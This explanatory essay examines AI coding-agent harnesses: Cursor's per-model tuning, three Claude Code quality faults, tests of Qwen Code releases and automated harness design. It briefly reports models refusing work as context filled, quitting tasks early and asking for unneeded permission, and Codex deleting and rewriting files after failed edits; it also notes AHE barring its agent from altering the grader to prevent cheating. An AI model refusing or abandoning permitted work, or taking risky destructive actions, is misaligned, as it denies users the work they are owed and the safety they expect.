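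Some adjustments apply to a whole family of models. Heule and Katz find that OpenAI's models follow instructions more literally, while Claude handles imprecise instructions better. Cursor therefore writes different instructions for each developer's models, and even for different versions of one model. It also gives each model the edit format used in its training.

Other adjustments address quirks of a single model. One model began refusing work as its context window filled up, on the grounds that the task seemed too big. This was similar to Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up too early. Cursor made the refusals less common by rewording the prompt.

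A harness also has to handle what users do, such as switching models in the middle of a conversation. The new model receives a history full of calls to tools it doesn't have. Cursor tells the model that it is taking over from another one and steers it away from those tools. Switching also loses the prompt cache, so the new model's first turn is slow and expensive. Cursor has tried summarizing the conversation when the user switches, which lowers the cost but can lose important details.

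### Measuring real use

Cursor tests its harness offline with public benchmarks and its own evaluation suite, CursorBench. These tests are quick but only approximate what users do, so Cursor also runs A/B tests, which give different users different versions of the harness at the same time. It compares the versions on response time, token use, tool calls and how often the prompt cache works.

None of these figures shows whether the agent did a good job, so Cursor uses two further measures. One is the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's code changes that remain in the user's code after a fixed time. For the other, a language model reads the user's next message to judge whether they are satisfied. They probably are if they move on to the next feature, and probably aren't if they paste in an error report.

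Both measures are imperfect, because people keep bad code they haven't read and delete good code when their plans change. An A/B test reduces this problem, because these users should be about equally common in both groups.

Cursor sometimes rejects a plausible idea after testing it live. When it tried a more expensive model for summarizing old context, the agent's work barely improved, and Cursor decided the gain wasn't worth the cost.

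Detecting small gains takes a lot of users. By a common rule of thumb, an 80% chance of detecting a difference *d* between two versions requires 16 × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² sessions per version, where *p* is the success rate. If 80% of sessions go well, a gain of 3 percentage points requires about 2,800 sessions per version, and a gain of 1 point requires 25,600. The true numbers are higher because sessions by the same user tend to resemble one another. A popular product can collect this much data quickly, but a small team may never have enough.

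Cursor also tracks failed tool calls. It treats every unexplained error as a bug in the harness and alerts engineers when the rate of these errors for any tool passes a fixed threshold. Errors with a known cause, such as a timeout, are harder to interpret, because a search may time out when the tool is slow or when the model writes a clumsy query for a huge codebase. So Cursor calculates a normal error rate for each tool with each model, and alerts engineers when errors rise well above it. Every week, an agent searches the logs for new or growing problems and files them for repair.

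In one concentrated effort, Cursor cut unexpected tool errors tenfold. Heule and Katz say that this brought all tool calls to at least 99% reliability, and often 99.9%. In a session with 100 calls, 99% reliability means one failure per session on average, while 99.9% means one every ten sessions. They don't report how many more tasks the agent completed, and they acknowledge that error rates are only an indirect sign of quality. Their account is therefore good evidence of how a company tunes a harness, but weaker evidence of how much the tuning adds.

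### Three faults in Claude Code

In the spring of 2026, many users complained that Claude Code had got worse. On April 23, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three separate changes, none of which involved the model's weights. Willison (2026), an independent developer, concluded that the complaints were justified and the harness was at fault.

Anthropic made the first change on March 4, when it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. Users could switch back to high effort, and Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most kept the default. Anthropic restored high effort as the default on April 7.

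The second change, on March 26, affected sessions idle for more than an hour. By then the prompt cache has expired, so the next message uses more of the user's allowance. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints*, Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team gave the extreme case of a user with 900,000 tokens of history, whose next message would use a significant share of that allowance. Anthropic meant to delete the old reasoning once, when the user came back, but a bug made the harness delete reasoning again on every later turn and keep only the latest block.

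Claude kept working, but with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices. It became forgetful, repeated itself and made odd choices of tool. Each deletion also caused a cache miss. Anthropic believes these misses are why some users reached their limits sooner than expected. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.

The third change came with the release of Claude Opus 4.7 on April 16. This model tended to write at length, so Anthropic added a line to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the harness sends with every call. The line limited Claude to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt to see what each one did and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7,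 and Anthropic removed the limit on April 20.

### Why Anthropic didn't catch them sooner

Anthropic's tests of reasoning effort correctly showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results and, on most tasks, much shorter waits. Anthropic then misjudged whether users cared more about quality or speed, and a larger evaluation suite would not have prevented that mistake.

The reasoning bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of software tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that someone had left idle for an hour, which few tests would reproduce. Two unrelated experiments also made the bug harder to find. One ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when engineers tried the public version. Finding the cause took more than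 a week. Anthropic later tested its automated reviewer on the faulty code. With access to all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug, but Opus 4.6 missed it.

Many of Anthropic's staff were also using builds meant for testing new features, so their daily work didn't fully test the product customers had. Cursor relies on staff use too, so it could have the same weakness.

Anthropic's usual tests were too narrow to catch the problem with the length limit. A drop of this size is also hard to detect. Liu and Han calculated that 445 tasks are enough to detect a 5-point difference. The number of tasks needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so a 3-point difference would take about 445 × (5/3)², or roughly 1,240.

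A test suite can also reward the wrong thing. According to Anthropic's guide to agent tests, the first tests for Claude Code covered narrow qualities, including concision. A test that rewards short replies can't, by itself, show that asking for brevity is making the code worse. The guide describes a similar difficulty with web search, where Anthropic had to test both that Claude searched when it should and that it didn't when it already knew the answer.

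The three faults were harder to recognize because they overlapped. Each affected different users at different times, so the complaints didn't fit a single cause. Anthropic began investigating the complaints in early March but at first couldn't distinguish them from normal variation in feedback.

One customer, Stella Laurenzo, a director of AI at the chip company AMD, had better evidence. She analyzed logs of more than 6,800 coding sessions, with nearly 235,000 tool calls, and found that Claude had started doing less research before editing files. TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'* reports that violations such as giving up early or asking for unnecessary permission rose from zero in early March to about 10 a day. Laurenzo suspected a February change that hid Claude's reasoning, but Cherny replied that it affected only the display. Laurenzo could detect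 the decline from her logs, but finding the causes took access to Anthropic's code and records.

Anthropic has since promised to have more staff use the public build and to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to the system prompt. It will also release risky changes gradually, and restrict instructions written for one model to that model.

OpenAI had done a similar investigation half a year earlier. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how the Codex team responded to complaints that followed the launch of GPT-5-Codex in September 2025. OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers and removed more than 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of a program on or off. A better feedback command let engineers trace a bad conversation to the hardware that had processed it, and they were soon sorting more than 100 reports a day.

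OpenAI found several problems with Codex, but no single large fault. Some older hardware gave slightly worse results, and repeated compaction made the agent less accurate. When an edit failed, the model sometimes deleted the file and wrote it again, which was risky if something interrupted it. A bug in how OpenAI restricted the model's output made it switch languages mid-answer in fewer than 0.25% of sessions. OpenAI then set up a permanent team to monitor how well Codex performs in real use.

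This account was public four months before Anthropic's first faulty change, yet Anthropic's staff were still using different builds. One drawback of following the advice is that somebody has to try new features before customers get them.

### What companies accumulate

Anthropic's guide suggests starting a test suite with 20 to 50 simple tasks based on real failures, and turning users' bug reports into new tasks. Once an agent passes a hard task reliably, the task can move to a second suite that checks whether later changes break anything. At Anthropic, a dedicated team runs the testing software, while product teams and specialists write most of the tasks.

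According to Anthropic's guide, a team with good tests can adapt to a new model in days, while its competitors spend weeks. Anthropic gives no measurements to support this. Cursor has extensive tests and still spends weeks on each model, but it does that work before the release and aims to get the most out of the model rather than just start using it.

Logs and usage data are harder for a newcomer to obtain. Cursor learns the normal error rates for each tool and model by watching real sessions, and measuring a Keep Rate requires users who keep or delete code. Hiner reports in *OpenAI's secret weapon underneath Codex* that Codex had about 10 million monthly users by mid-2026. Codex's harness also runs ChatGPT Work, OpenAI's agent for a wider audience.

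Engineers also develop judgement about which lines of a prompt matter, and testing can replace only part of that judgement. For a 200-line system prompt, removing one line at a time takes 200 experiments. At 1,240 tasks each, that is 248,000 runs for a single model. Lines can also affect one another. Anthropic found that the length limit did its damage in combination with other changes to the prompt, and 200 lines form 19,900 pairs. Nobody can test them all, so engineers have to guess which ones are worth testing.

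Some of this stock loses its value as models change. Instructions that correct one model's habits may be useless for the next, and Cursor has removed most of the guardrails it built for early models. Tests also become outdated. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 at first because the company's tests didn't include the longer and more complex tasks on which the model had improved, so it had to build new tests.

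Knowing the code itself may matter less than at an ordinary software company. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude writes roughly 90% of Claude Code's code and that, according to the team, nobody has a complete picture of it. If so, the team depends heavily on tests and reviews to know what a change will do.

### About two years of practice

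As of December 2026, these companies have been building and tuning their harnesses for only about two years. Cursor began developing its agent in late 2024, and Claude Code and Codex followed in February and April 2025.

Companies have made many changes in that time. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted releases of five open-source harnesses up to February 2026 and compared them with two established programming tools, VS Code and GitHub CLI.

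| Program | First release | Releases per week |
|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | May 2025 | 18.0 |
| Codex | April 2025 | 12.4 |
| Gemini CLI | June 2025 | 10.3 |
| Qwen Code | August 2025 | 10.0 |
| OpenHands CLI | November 2025 | 1.5 |
| VS Code | November 2015 | 0.8 |
| GitHub CLI | February 2020 | 0.6 |

These counts appear to include previews and nightly builds. Fewer than 50 of Qwen Code's 288 releases seem to have been stable versions. Claude Code isn't open source, but Anthropic's *Claude Code changelog* lists about 130 versions between April 20 and September 18, 2026, or about six a week.

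### Thirty-five releases of Qwen Code

All this activity doesn't necessarily make an agent better. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested 35 successive releases of Qwen Code, the harness that Alibaba makes for its Qwen models. They used the same open-weight model, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Instruct, with every release and hosted it themselves so that nobody could update it unnoticed. They ran each release twice on 50 repair tasks from SWE-bench Verified, for 3,500 runs in total.

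The share of tasks solved ranged from 23% to 39% and averaged 30.5%. One of the earliest versions had the best score. The researchers tested for a trend with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if every release beats the one before it, −1 if every release does worse, and about 0 if order makes no difference. It came to 0.208, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.231).

Token use rose from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest, an increase of more than 70%. Later releases sent a starting text about 8% longer and took 18% more turns. Because the harness resends the history every turn, 18% more turns would raise the total by about 39% (1.18² ≈ 1.39). These two changes therefore explain much of the increase, but not all.

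In version 0.1.5 of Qwen Code, developers rewrote the search tools and changed how the harness presents tool output. Token use jumped, while the share of tasks solved stayed at 26%. The project's public testing system would not have caught this, because its more than 300 tests checked whether the software ran correctly, and none gave the agent a programming task or limited its token use. Ben Sghaier and colleagues put the jump in token use at 52% in one passage and 139% in another, so the overall trend they report is more reliable than their figures for single releases.

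Some of the ups and downs are due to chance. Each release ran each task twice, and the two outcomes differed 12.3% of the time. Two runs of a task with success probability *p* differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*), so the average of *p*(1 − *p*) is about 0.0615. Over 100 runs, the standard deviation of a release's score is then √(0.0615/100), or about 2.5 points. With that much noise, the scores of 35 identical releases would typically span about 10 points, compared with the 16 points observed. Ben Sghaier and colleagues are therefore too confident in attributing the fluctuations to the harness alone, although some releases probably did differ.

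The study could also have missed a modest improvement. A 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from roughly −0.13 to 0.51, which includes a moderate upward trend.

### What a fixed model can and cannot show

The model stayed the same, so any change in quality can't be explained in the usual way, by a change in the model. People who kept using this model and installed each update paid for more tokens on repairs like these and got no clear improvement.

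It doesn't show whether Qwen Code got better with the models its developers were working towards. Alibaba was also releasing stronger models while these versions came out. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) lists Alibaba's figure for one of them, Qwen3-Coder-Next, as 70.6% on SWE-bench Verified. That score comes from a different setup, so it can't be compared exactly with 30.5%, but the gap is large. A harness change that lets a strong model plan a longer piece of work might do nothing for a weaker one, or even make it perform worse.

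The tests also limited each task to ten minutes. Later releases took more turns, so the limit may have cut off more of their attempts. Much of the developers' work had nothing to do with repairing bugs. One of the largest changes added support for other languages to the interface and the model's replies, which could help users without changing the score.

Qwen Code may also be a poor guide to companies that tune more systematically. Its public pipeline did not test the agent's success or token use, the kind of evidence Cursor uses to make decisions. A harness change that targets a known problem can improve results a great deal without any change to the model, as Lewis found with trimming in small context windows.

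During its 2025 investigation, OpenAI tested every version of the Codex command-line program from 0.40 onwards. Version 0.45, which improved the editing tool, performed equally well on a number of tests and used about 10% fewer tokens. This evidence covers only a short period, and Tibo gives no scores, but it suggests that even careful tuning may reduce the tokens used per task before it increases the number of tasks solved.

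## Do better models need less of a harness?

Better models make some parts of a harness unnecessary, and builders have deleted much of what they wrote for the models of 2024 and 2025. Other parts, such as permissions, serve purposes that have little to do with a model's weaknesses. For familiar work such as repairing bugs, elaborate harnesses now outperform simple ones by less than they used to. On harder tasks, though, the strongest models sometimes gain the most from a better harness.

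McAteer argues that training keeps building the harness's functions into models' weights, while engineers delete the parts of the harness that the models no longer need. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) gives a reason to expect this. Builders add parts to a harness because they assume the model can't do something alone, and that assumption may no longer hold for a better model.

### Parts that builders removed

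Developers call Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up early near its context limit "context anxiety". Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, reports in *Rebuilding Devin for Claude Sonnet 4.5* (2025) that the model took shortcuts or left tasks unfinished even when it had plenty of room, and that it consistently underestimated how many tokens it had left. Cognition put reminders at both the start and the end of the prompt. It also found that switching on the model's million-token window but using only 200,000 tokens of it worked well.

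Anthropic's remedy, restarting the agent with an empty context, made the harness slower, more complicated and more expensive to run. Claude Opus 4.5 didn't rush when Anthropic used it in the same harness, so the restarts were no longer needed.

This example shows how quickly a part of a harness can become unnecessary, but it is weak evidence for a steady trend toward needing less of a harness. Cognition first saw the problem in one model, and it was gone in another. A future model could have a new quirk that needs a new fix.

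The engineer who built Anthropic's game-maker harness also removed a part that had made up for a more general weakness. With Opus 4.5, the coding agent worked on one feature at a time. With Opus 4.6, the engineer stopped dividing the work this way, and the agent worked coherently on a music program for more than two hours. The engineer kept the planner, because without it the agent started building before it had a specification and produced a program with fewer features.

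Cursor has removed more. Heule and Katz recall that in late 2024 its harness showed the model any code errors after every edit, returned more lines of a file when the model asked for too few, and limited the number of tool calls per turn. It also began each session with material such as the folder layout and code that resembled the user's request. Most of this is gone, though Cursor still supplies a few facts, such as the operating system and recently viewed files, and lets the model look up the rest. Builders don't all agree on what models no longer need. LangChain, for example, added a folder listing to its own harness in 2026.

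Vercel made the most drastic cut, removing most of the tools from an internal agent that answers questions about company data by writing database queries. The claim that success rose from 80% to 100% comes from Vercel's *We removed 80% of our agent's tools*, from December 2025. The test had only five questions, of which the old agent answered four and the new one answered all five. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would also get all five right about a third of the time. Later accounts say Vercel went from 15 tools to 2, but the code it published lists 17 old tools.

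The reductions in time and token use are more convincing. Average time fell from 275 seconds to 77, and average token use from about 102,000 to 61,000. The old agent took 100 steps on the question it failed, while the new one answered it successfully in 19. But both agents used Opus 4.5, so the test can't show whether the old tools had helped an earlier model. Vercel also says the simple design worked only because its data files were already well documented.

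Builders can also remove part of a harness too early. Cognition noticed that Sonnet 4.5 wrote notes to itself without being asked, and tried using them instead of Devin's memory system. The notes left out important details, and performance fell.

### Shrinking gaps on SWE-bench Verified

Public scores seem to show the same trend. In SWE-bench Verified results that Guo and colleagues collected in June 2026, GPT-4o's scores differed by about 16 points across harnesses and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 20, while Claude Opus 4's and Opus 4.5's each differed by only about 4. With Opus 4.5, the 100-line mini-SWE-agent solved 76.8% of the tasks, and OpenHands, a full framework, solved 77.6%.

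These figures exaggerate the trend. The 20-point spread depends on one low score, from an entry labelled June 2024, and the other five harnesses are within 4.6 points of one another. In the 4-point spread, the lowest score is from Opus 4 and the other two are from Opus 4.5. Reasoning settings differ too. At medium reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 74.4% in mini-SWE-agent. Guo and colleagues warn against treating the collection as a controlled experiment.

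Following one pair of harnesses across several models gives a fairer comparison. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists such pairs from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. The table compares mini-SWE-agent with a harness that has dedicated tools. The last column divides the gain by the share of tasks mini-SWE-agent failed.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | With tools (%) | Gain (points) | Gain as share of failures |
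|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.8 | 63.2 | 10.4 | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 64.9 | 72.4 | 7.5 | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 67.6 | 73.2 | 5.6 | 17% |

The gain from the harness fell by almost half in points, but much of that drop is a ceiling effect, because a stronger model leaves fewer failures for a harness to fix. The gain fell much less as a share of those failures.

The ceiling on scores also affects the comparison in *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026). Harnesses written by AI models raised the average score of GPT-5.4-mini from 0.488 to 0.750 and that of the stronger Gemini 3.5 Flash from 0.761 to 0.871. The weaker model gained more than twice as much, but it also had more room to improve. The harnesses closed 51% of the gap to a perfect score for GPT-5.4-mini and 46% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

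The UK government's AI Security Institute had the same difficulty interpreting its results. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, compared the strongest model in a simple ReAct loop with the strongest model in the best harness from outside developers. On SWE-bench, the better harness's advantage peaked at almost 40% in late 2024, and later results suggested the gap was closing. Until then, a new model in the simple loop had never matched the previous generation's best agent. The Institute could not tell whether harnesses had started to matter less, the benchmark had become too easy, or developers had not yet caught up with the newest models.

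On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which left more room for improvement, the gaps between harnesses stayed wide. Among the 20 models that Guo and colleagues could compare in at least three harnesses, the median gap between the best and worst harness was 13.6 points. Claude Opus 4.6 scored from 58.0% to 76.4%, depending on the harness. These are leaderboard entries, so differences in tuning may explain some of the gap.

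### Comparing stronger and weaker models

Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for stronger models and ran an experiment to test this. Starace preregistered the experiment, publishing the predictions and methods before collecting the data. GAIA's questions for a general assistant can require web searches, reading files and several steps of reasoning.

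The experiment used five models and three harnesses. One harness was a ReAct loop, another split the work among a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before acting. Each agent had three attempts at 139 questions. The table shows the gap between the best and worst harness for the three Claude models, in percentage points.

| | Haiku 4.5 (weakest) | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 (strongest) |
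|---|---|---|---|
| Easier questions | 25 | 13 | 3 |
| Harder questions | 26 | 22 | 28 |

The prediction held only on the easier questions. On the harder ones, Opus scored 56% in the ReAct loop and 84% with the planner, actor and rater. Models from other companies varied less. GPT-5.5's gap was 4 points on the easier questions and 6 on the harder ones.

The Claude figures leave out runs affected by a fault in Anthropic's service. Counting those runs as failures halves Opus's gap on the harder questions to 14 points and raises its gap on the easier ones to 13. The ReAct loop also had different tools from the other two harnesses, including a web browser instead of a search tool, which may explain part of the original 28-point gap. Starace ran every model with reasoning turned off, which may have made a separate planning step more useful than usual. These problems make the experiment poor evidence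 for any particular design, but it still gives good reason to doubt a general rule that stronger models need less help.

The larger experiment by Hu and colleagues suggests that whether better models need less of a harness depends on the task. They ran ten open-weight models in mini-SWE-agent and in OpenCode, a more elaborate harness. On 300 bug repairs, OpenCode's lead over mini-SWE-agent shrank from about 6 points with the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 with the strongest. Among DeepSeek models, OpenCode helped those of middling strength most, and its lead was only 0.6 points with the strongest.

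The pattern was closer to the reverse on ProgramBench, where an agent must write a whole program that behaves like an existing one. On a sample of 70 tasks, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. On all 200 tasks, OpenCode raised Qwen3.7-Max's score from 42.9 to 51.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro's from 45.1 to 52.5.

Weak models may gain little from a complex harness because they can't use what it offers. *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit* (2026) reports that weak models often failed to load the instructions relevant to a task, or loaded them but didn't follow them. A harness would then help most on tasks slightly beyond what the model can do alone. Anthropic's engineer came to a similar view of the evaluator in the game-maker harness, which caught important problems throughout the work when the model was Opus 4.5. With Opus 4.6, the evaluator was a waste of money on tasks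 the model could now do reliably, but still worth its cost on harder ones.

### Does the work move to longer tasks?

If harnesses help most with tasks at the edge of a model's ability, developers will probably build them for more ambitious tasks as models improve. Anthropic's engineer expects this, and the music program offers some evidence for it. Opus 4.6 built most of the program without help, but the evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. The run took about four hours and cost $124.

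Heule and Katz go further and predict that harnesses will become more important. They expect future systems to use one agent for planning, another for quick edits and another for debugging, with the harness choosing among them and combining their work. Cursor sells a harness, so it has an interest in this being true.

Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026), in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, found strong evidence against this prediction on one kind of long task. Their agents had 24 hours to compete in past machine-learning contests, where the goal is to train a model that predicts accurately. Researchers have built elaborate harnesses for this work, with search trees and teams of agents.

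Brilliantov and colleagues started with a harness in which the model could only write a script for the harness to run. They measured the largest improvement when they let the model use files and run commands itself. After that, no search strategy or team of agents gave a significant gain. When three agents worked in parallel and could message one another, the share of contests in which they won a medal fell from 56% to 33%.

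They then compared a single long session with four published harnesses. With the open-weight model GLM 5.2, the single session won medals in 62.5% of contests, compared with 47.1% for the best of the four. A weaker model, Gemma 4 31B, did better on average in one of the elaborate harnesses than in the single session, although the difference could be due to chance. The single session cost about $12 per run in model fees, compared with $2 for one of the other harnesses, because it re-sent its growing history at every step.

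Brilliantov and colleagues acknowledge that they may have tuned their own harness more carefully than the others. The single session still needed a harness to run commands, manage background jobs and tell the model to continue whenever it stopped early, so their result doesn't mean that a strong model can do without one.

It is not clear why extra structure helped on ProgramBench but not in these contests. One possible reason is that an agent in a contest can measure its progress by checking its predictions against known answers, while on ProgramBench it has to decide which behaviors of the original program to examine. In one task, an agent in mini-SWE-agent ran the original program 133 times and passed 25% of the tests. In a fuller harness that Hu and colleagues built, it ran the program 43 times and passed 68%.

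Some simple parts of a harness also become more useful as models improve. On BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% no matter how much compaction Anthropic allowed. With the same setup, more compaction helped the newer models, which were better at choosing what to keep. Opus 4.5 reached 68% and Opus 4.6 reached 84%.

### Parts that do not depend on a weak model

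Permissions, sandboxes and durable records would be useful even with a model that never made a mistake. A company would still need to control who can spend its money and to find out afterwards what happened.

A shell command reaches the harness as a line of text, whether it lists files or deletes them. Anthropic therefore recommends dedicated tools for actions that are hard to undo. A tool for calling an outside service, for example, gives the harness the details of the call in labelled fields, which it can check, record or show to the user for approval. The tool adds control rather than ability, since the model could do the same job from the command line.

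Better models can even increase the need for such parts, which is partly why Anthropic moved access keys out of the agent's reach. Earlier models struggled to keep track of several working environments, so Anthropic gave each agent one. Once newer models could handle several, having only one limited them, and Anthropic had to build a system that could connect an agent to many.

Anthropic compares that system to an operating system. Programs can read a file from a modern drive with the same command they used for a disk in the 1970s, because the command doesn't depend on the hardware. In the same way, the session log and the sandbox should keep working when Anthropic replaces the model or the loop that calls it.

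These parts can still change. Claude Code has a mode in which a second Claude model judges whether each command is safe, a judgement that fixed rules used to make. This reduces the need for dedicated tools, but the harness still has to block any command the model judges unsafe.

### What training cannot absorb

A developer could try to move a harness's benefits into the weights by training a model on records of the harness at work. Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) proved in *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* that, under certain assumptions about the model, this can't always succeed.

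Their example is deciding whether any route leads from junction *s* to junction *t* in a city whose *N* junctions are joined by one-way streets. In a table *A*, the entry *A*(*u*, *v*) is 1 if a street leads from junction *u* to junction *v*, and 0 otherwise.

With a harness, the model only has to answer questions such as "does a street lead from *u* to *v*?" by looking up one entry. The harness keeps a list of the junctions reached so far, starting with *s*. For each junction on the list, it queries the model to find streets to new junctions, adds those junctions to the list, and stops when it reaches *t* or finds nothing new. This takes at most *N*² questions.

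Without the harness, a trained model receives the whole table and must answer by itself. It has a fixed number of layers and can write only a short chain of reasoning, of about *c* · log₂(*n*) tokens, where *n* is the length of the input and *c* is a constant. For an input of a million symbols, log₂(*n*) is about 20. The proof then has three steps:

1. Under standard assumptions about numerical precision, a model with a fixed number of layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. These are problems that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve.
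2. Short reasoning doesn't get the model out of this class. If there are *k* possible tokens, there are about *k*^(*c* log₂ *n*) = *n*^(*c* log₂ *k*) possible chains. That number is a fixed power of *n*, so a circuit of reasonable size can check every chain at once.
3. The route problem is among the hardest in another class, NL, which covers problems that need very little memory if a machine can guess the right steps. A model that solved it for every city would place all of NL inside TC⁰. Most experts believe this is impossible, and the proof assumes that they are right.

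The theorem supports giving a model a loop and some outside memory, but it doesn't show that people will have to keep designing elaborate harnesses. It concerns solving every possible case, so a trained model might still find most routes in practice. It also doesn't cover models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning, as many now do. And the search is a short, standard program that a model with a command line could write and run itself.

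Experiments by Gai and colleagues also show that a model can learn to do without some harnesses if it is larger or reasons at greater length. Qwen3-1.7B, a small model, solved 43.6% of a set of competition mathematics problems in a harness that called it 85 times per problem and merged the answers. After training on records of such runs, the same model solved only about 36% in a single attempt, while a model with 4 billion parameters matched the harness's score. In a separate arithmetic task with 20 steps, a small model without the harness did as well as one with it once it had learned to write out at least 19 of the steps.

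### How long harness know-how lasts

Knowledge of one model's quirks may be useful for only a few months. Cognition published its advice on context anxiety on September 29, 2025, and by December 22 Vercel was using Opus 4.5, which didn't have the problem. A company that led its rivals only in such fixes would have to rebuild its lead with each new model. When a new model makes a fix unnecessary, everyone with access to that model benefits, including competitors who never knew about the fix.

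Knowledge of how to build sandboxes, permissions and reliable records should stay useful for longer, because a better model doesn't remove the need for them. Much of this work is also ordinary software engineering, which many companies already know how to do.

The skill of finding out what a new model needs from its harness probably stays useful longest. People develop it through trials such as Anthropic's removal of harness components one at a time and Cognition's attempt to do without Devin's memory system. Someone who copies a finished harness also copies the parts that don't help, and needs the same skill to identify them.

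## Can AI systems design harnesses themselves?

AI systems can turn a basic harness into one that scores about as well as good handmade ones, at least when they can practise on tasks with reliable grading. There is less evidence that they can improve an already good harness in ways that help on new tasks. If automatic search for better harnesses worked well everywhere, a company could pay for computing instead of hiring engineers who know how to read logs and tune a harness by hand.

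### The search procedure

The model stays fixed, and the goal is to find the harness *H* with the highest average grade, E[*r*(τ, *x*)]. Here *x* is a task, τ is the record of the agent's attempt at it in harness *H*, and *r* is the grade. Nobody can work out this average by reading the code, so the search has to run each candidate and measure it. Most systems use some version of this procedure:

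1. Run a starting harness on a set of practice tasks, and save its code, logs and scores in an archive.
2. Have a model, the proposer, read the archive and look for the causes of failures.
3. Have the proposer write one or more changed versions of the harness.
4. Check that each new version runs, then try it on the practice tasks.
5. Add the new code, logs and scores to the archive.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.
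7. Keep the best version and test it on tasks that played no part in the search.

*Inefficiencies of Meta Agents for Agent Design* (2025) describes a simpler version of the loop, in which the proposer works from a selection of earlier designs and their scores.

### From ADAS to Meta-Harness

*Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, or ADAS (Hu, Lu and Clune, 2024), describes an early system of this kind. GPT-4 wrote agents for a cheaper model, GPT-3.5, over 25 to 30 rounds. These agents only answered questions and did not carry out long tasks. On unseen mathematics problems, the best of them scored 53.4%, compared with 39.0% for the best hand-designed agent. On graduate-level science questions, the scores were 34.6% and 31.6%, a gap that could be due to chance.

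The proposer received each agent's score but not a detailed record of what the agent did. Hu, Lu and Clune suggested adding such records, and *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did so. Its proposer, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, could search a folder containing the code, scores and full logs of every earlier candidate. In the most demanding setting, it read a median of 82 files per round. A typical search tested about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds and took a few hours.

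The logs helped the proposer a lot. In a text classification experiment, the best harness scored 41.3% on the practice tasks when the proposer saw only code and scores, and 56.7% when it also saw the logs. With written summaries in place of the logs, the best harness scored 38.7%, so the summaries apparently left out the useful details.

In another search, the first two candidates combined code fixes with a rewritten prompt, and both did worse than the starting harness. Much as an engineer might, the proposer guessed that the prompt was to blame and tested the code fixes separately. It later added a feature without changing the existing parts, which produced the best harness of that search.

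On Terminal-Bench 2, the best harness from the search solved 76.4% of the tasks with Opus 4.6. Terminus-KIRA, one of the two handmade harnesses the search started from, solved 74.7%, so the gain was one or two tasks out of 89. A handmade harness called ForgeCode scored higher, at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that result from the public code.

They also searched for a harness that helps models solve olympiad problems by looking up similar solved ones. On 200 unseen problems, the harness raised five models' scores by an average of 4.7 points compared with no lookup, but by only 1.3 points compared with an ordinary keyword search.

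### AHE

*Agentic Harness Engineering* (AHE; Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started from a harness whose only tool was a command line. It used GPT-5.4 for three agents. One attempted the tasks, another studied the logs and wrote a report on each task, and a third edited the harness.

With every edit, the third agent had to record which failing tasks it expected to fix and which passing tasks it might break. After the next round, the system compared these predictions with the results and reversed edits that had not worked. The agent could not change the grader, the model or the model's reasoning setting, which ruled out some easy ways to cheat.

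Ten rounds of AHE took about 32 hours and raised the score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Codex scored 71.9% overall but did slightly better than AHE on the 30 hardest tasks.

The agent was much better at predicting what its edits would fix than what they would break. About a third of the tasks it expected to fix started passing, roughly five times the rate for random guesses. But it predicted only about one in nine of the tasks that stopped passing.

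Lin and colleagues also tested parts of the finished harness by adding each one separately to the starting harness. The memory file, which held 12 lessons from earlier failures, alone raised the score to 75.3%. The new tools raised it to 73.0%, while the new system prompt lowered it to 67.4%. On the hardest tasks, the complete harness scored lower than the memory file alone (53.3% versus 63.3%) because several parts made the agent repeat the same checks and use up its time.

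They then ran the finished harness with models from three other families, without any further search. The table shows the percentage of Terminal-Bench 2 tasks solved.

| Model | Starting harness | AHE harness | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 51.7 | 61.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 56.2 | 62.5 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 36.5 | 41.6 | 5.1 |

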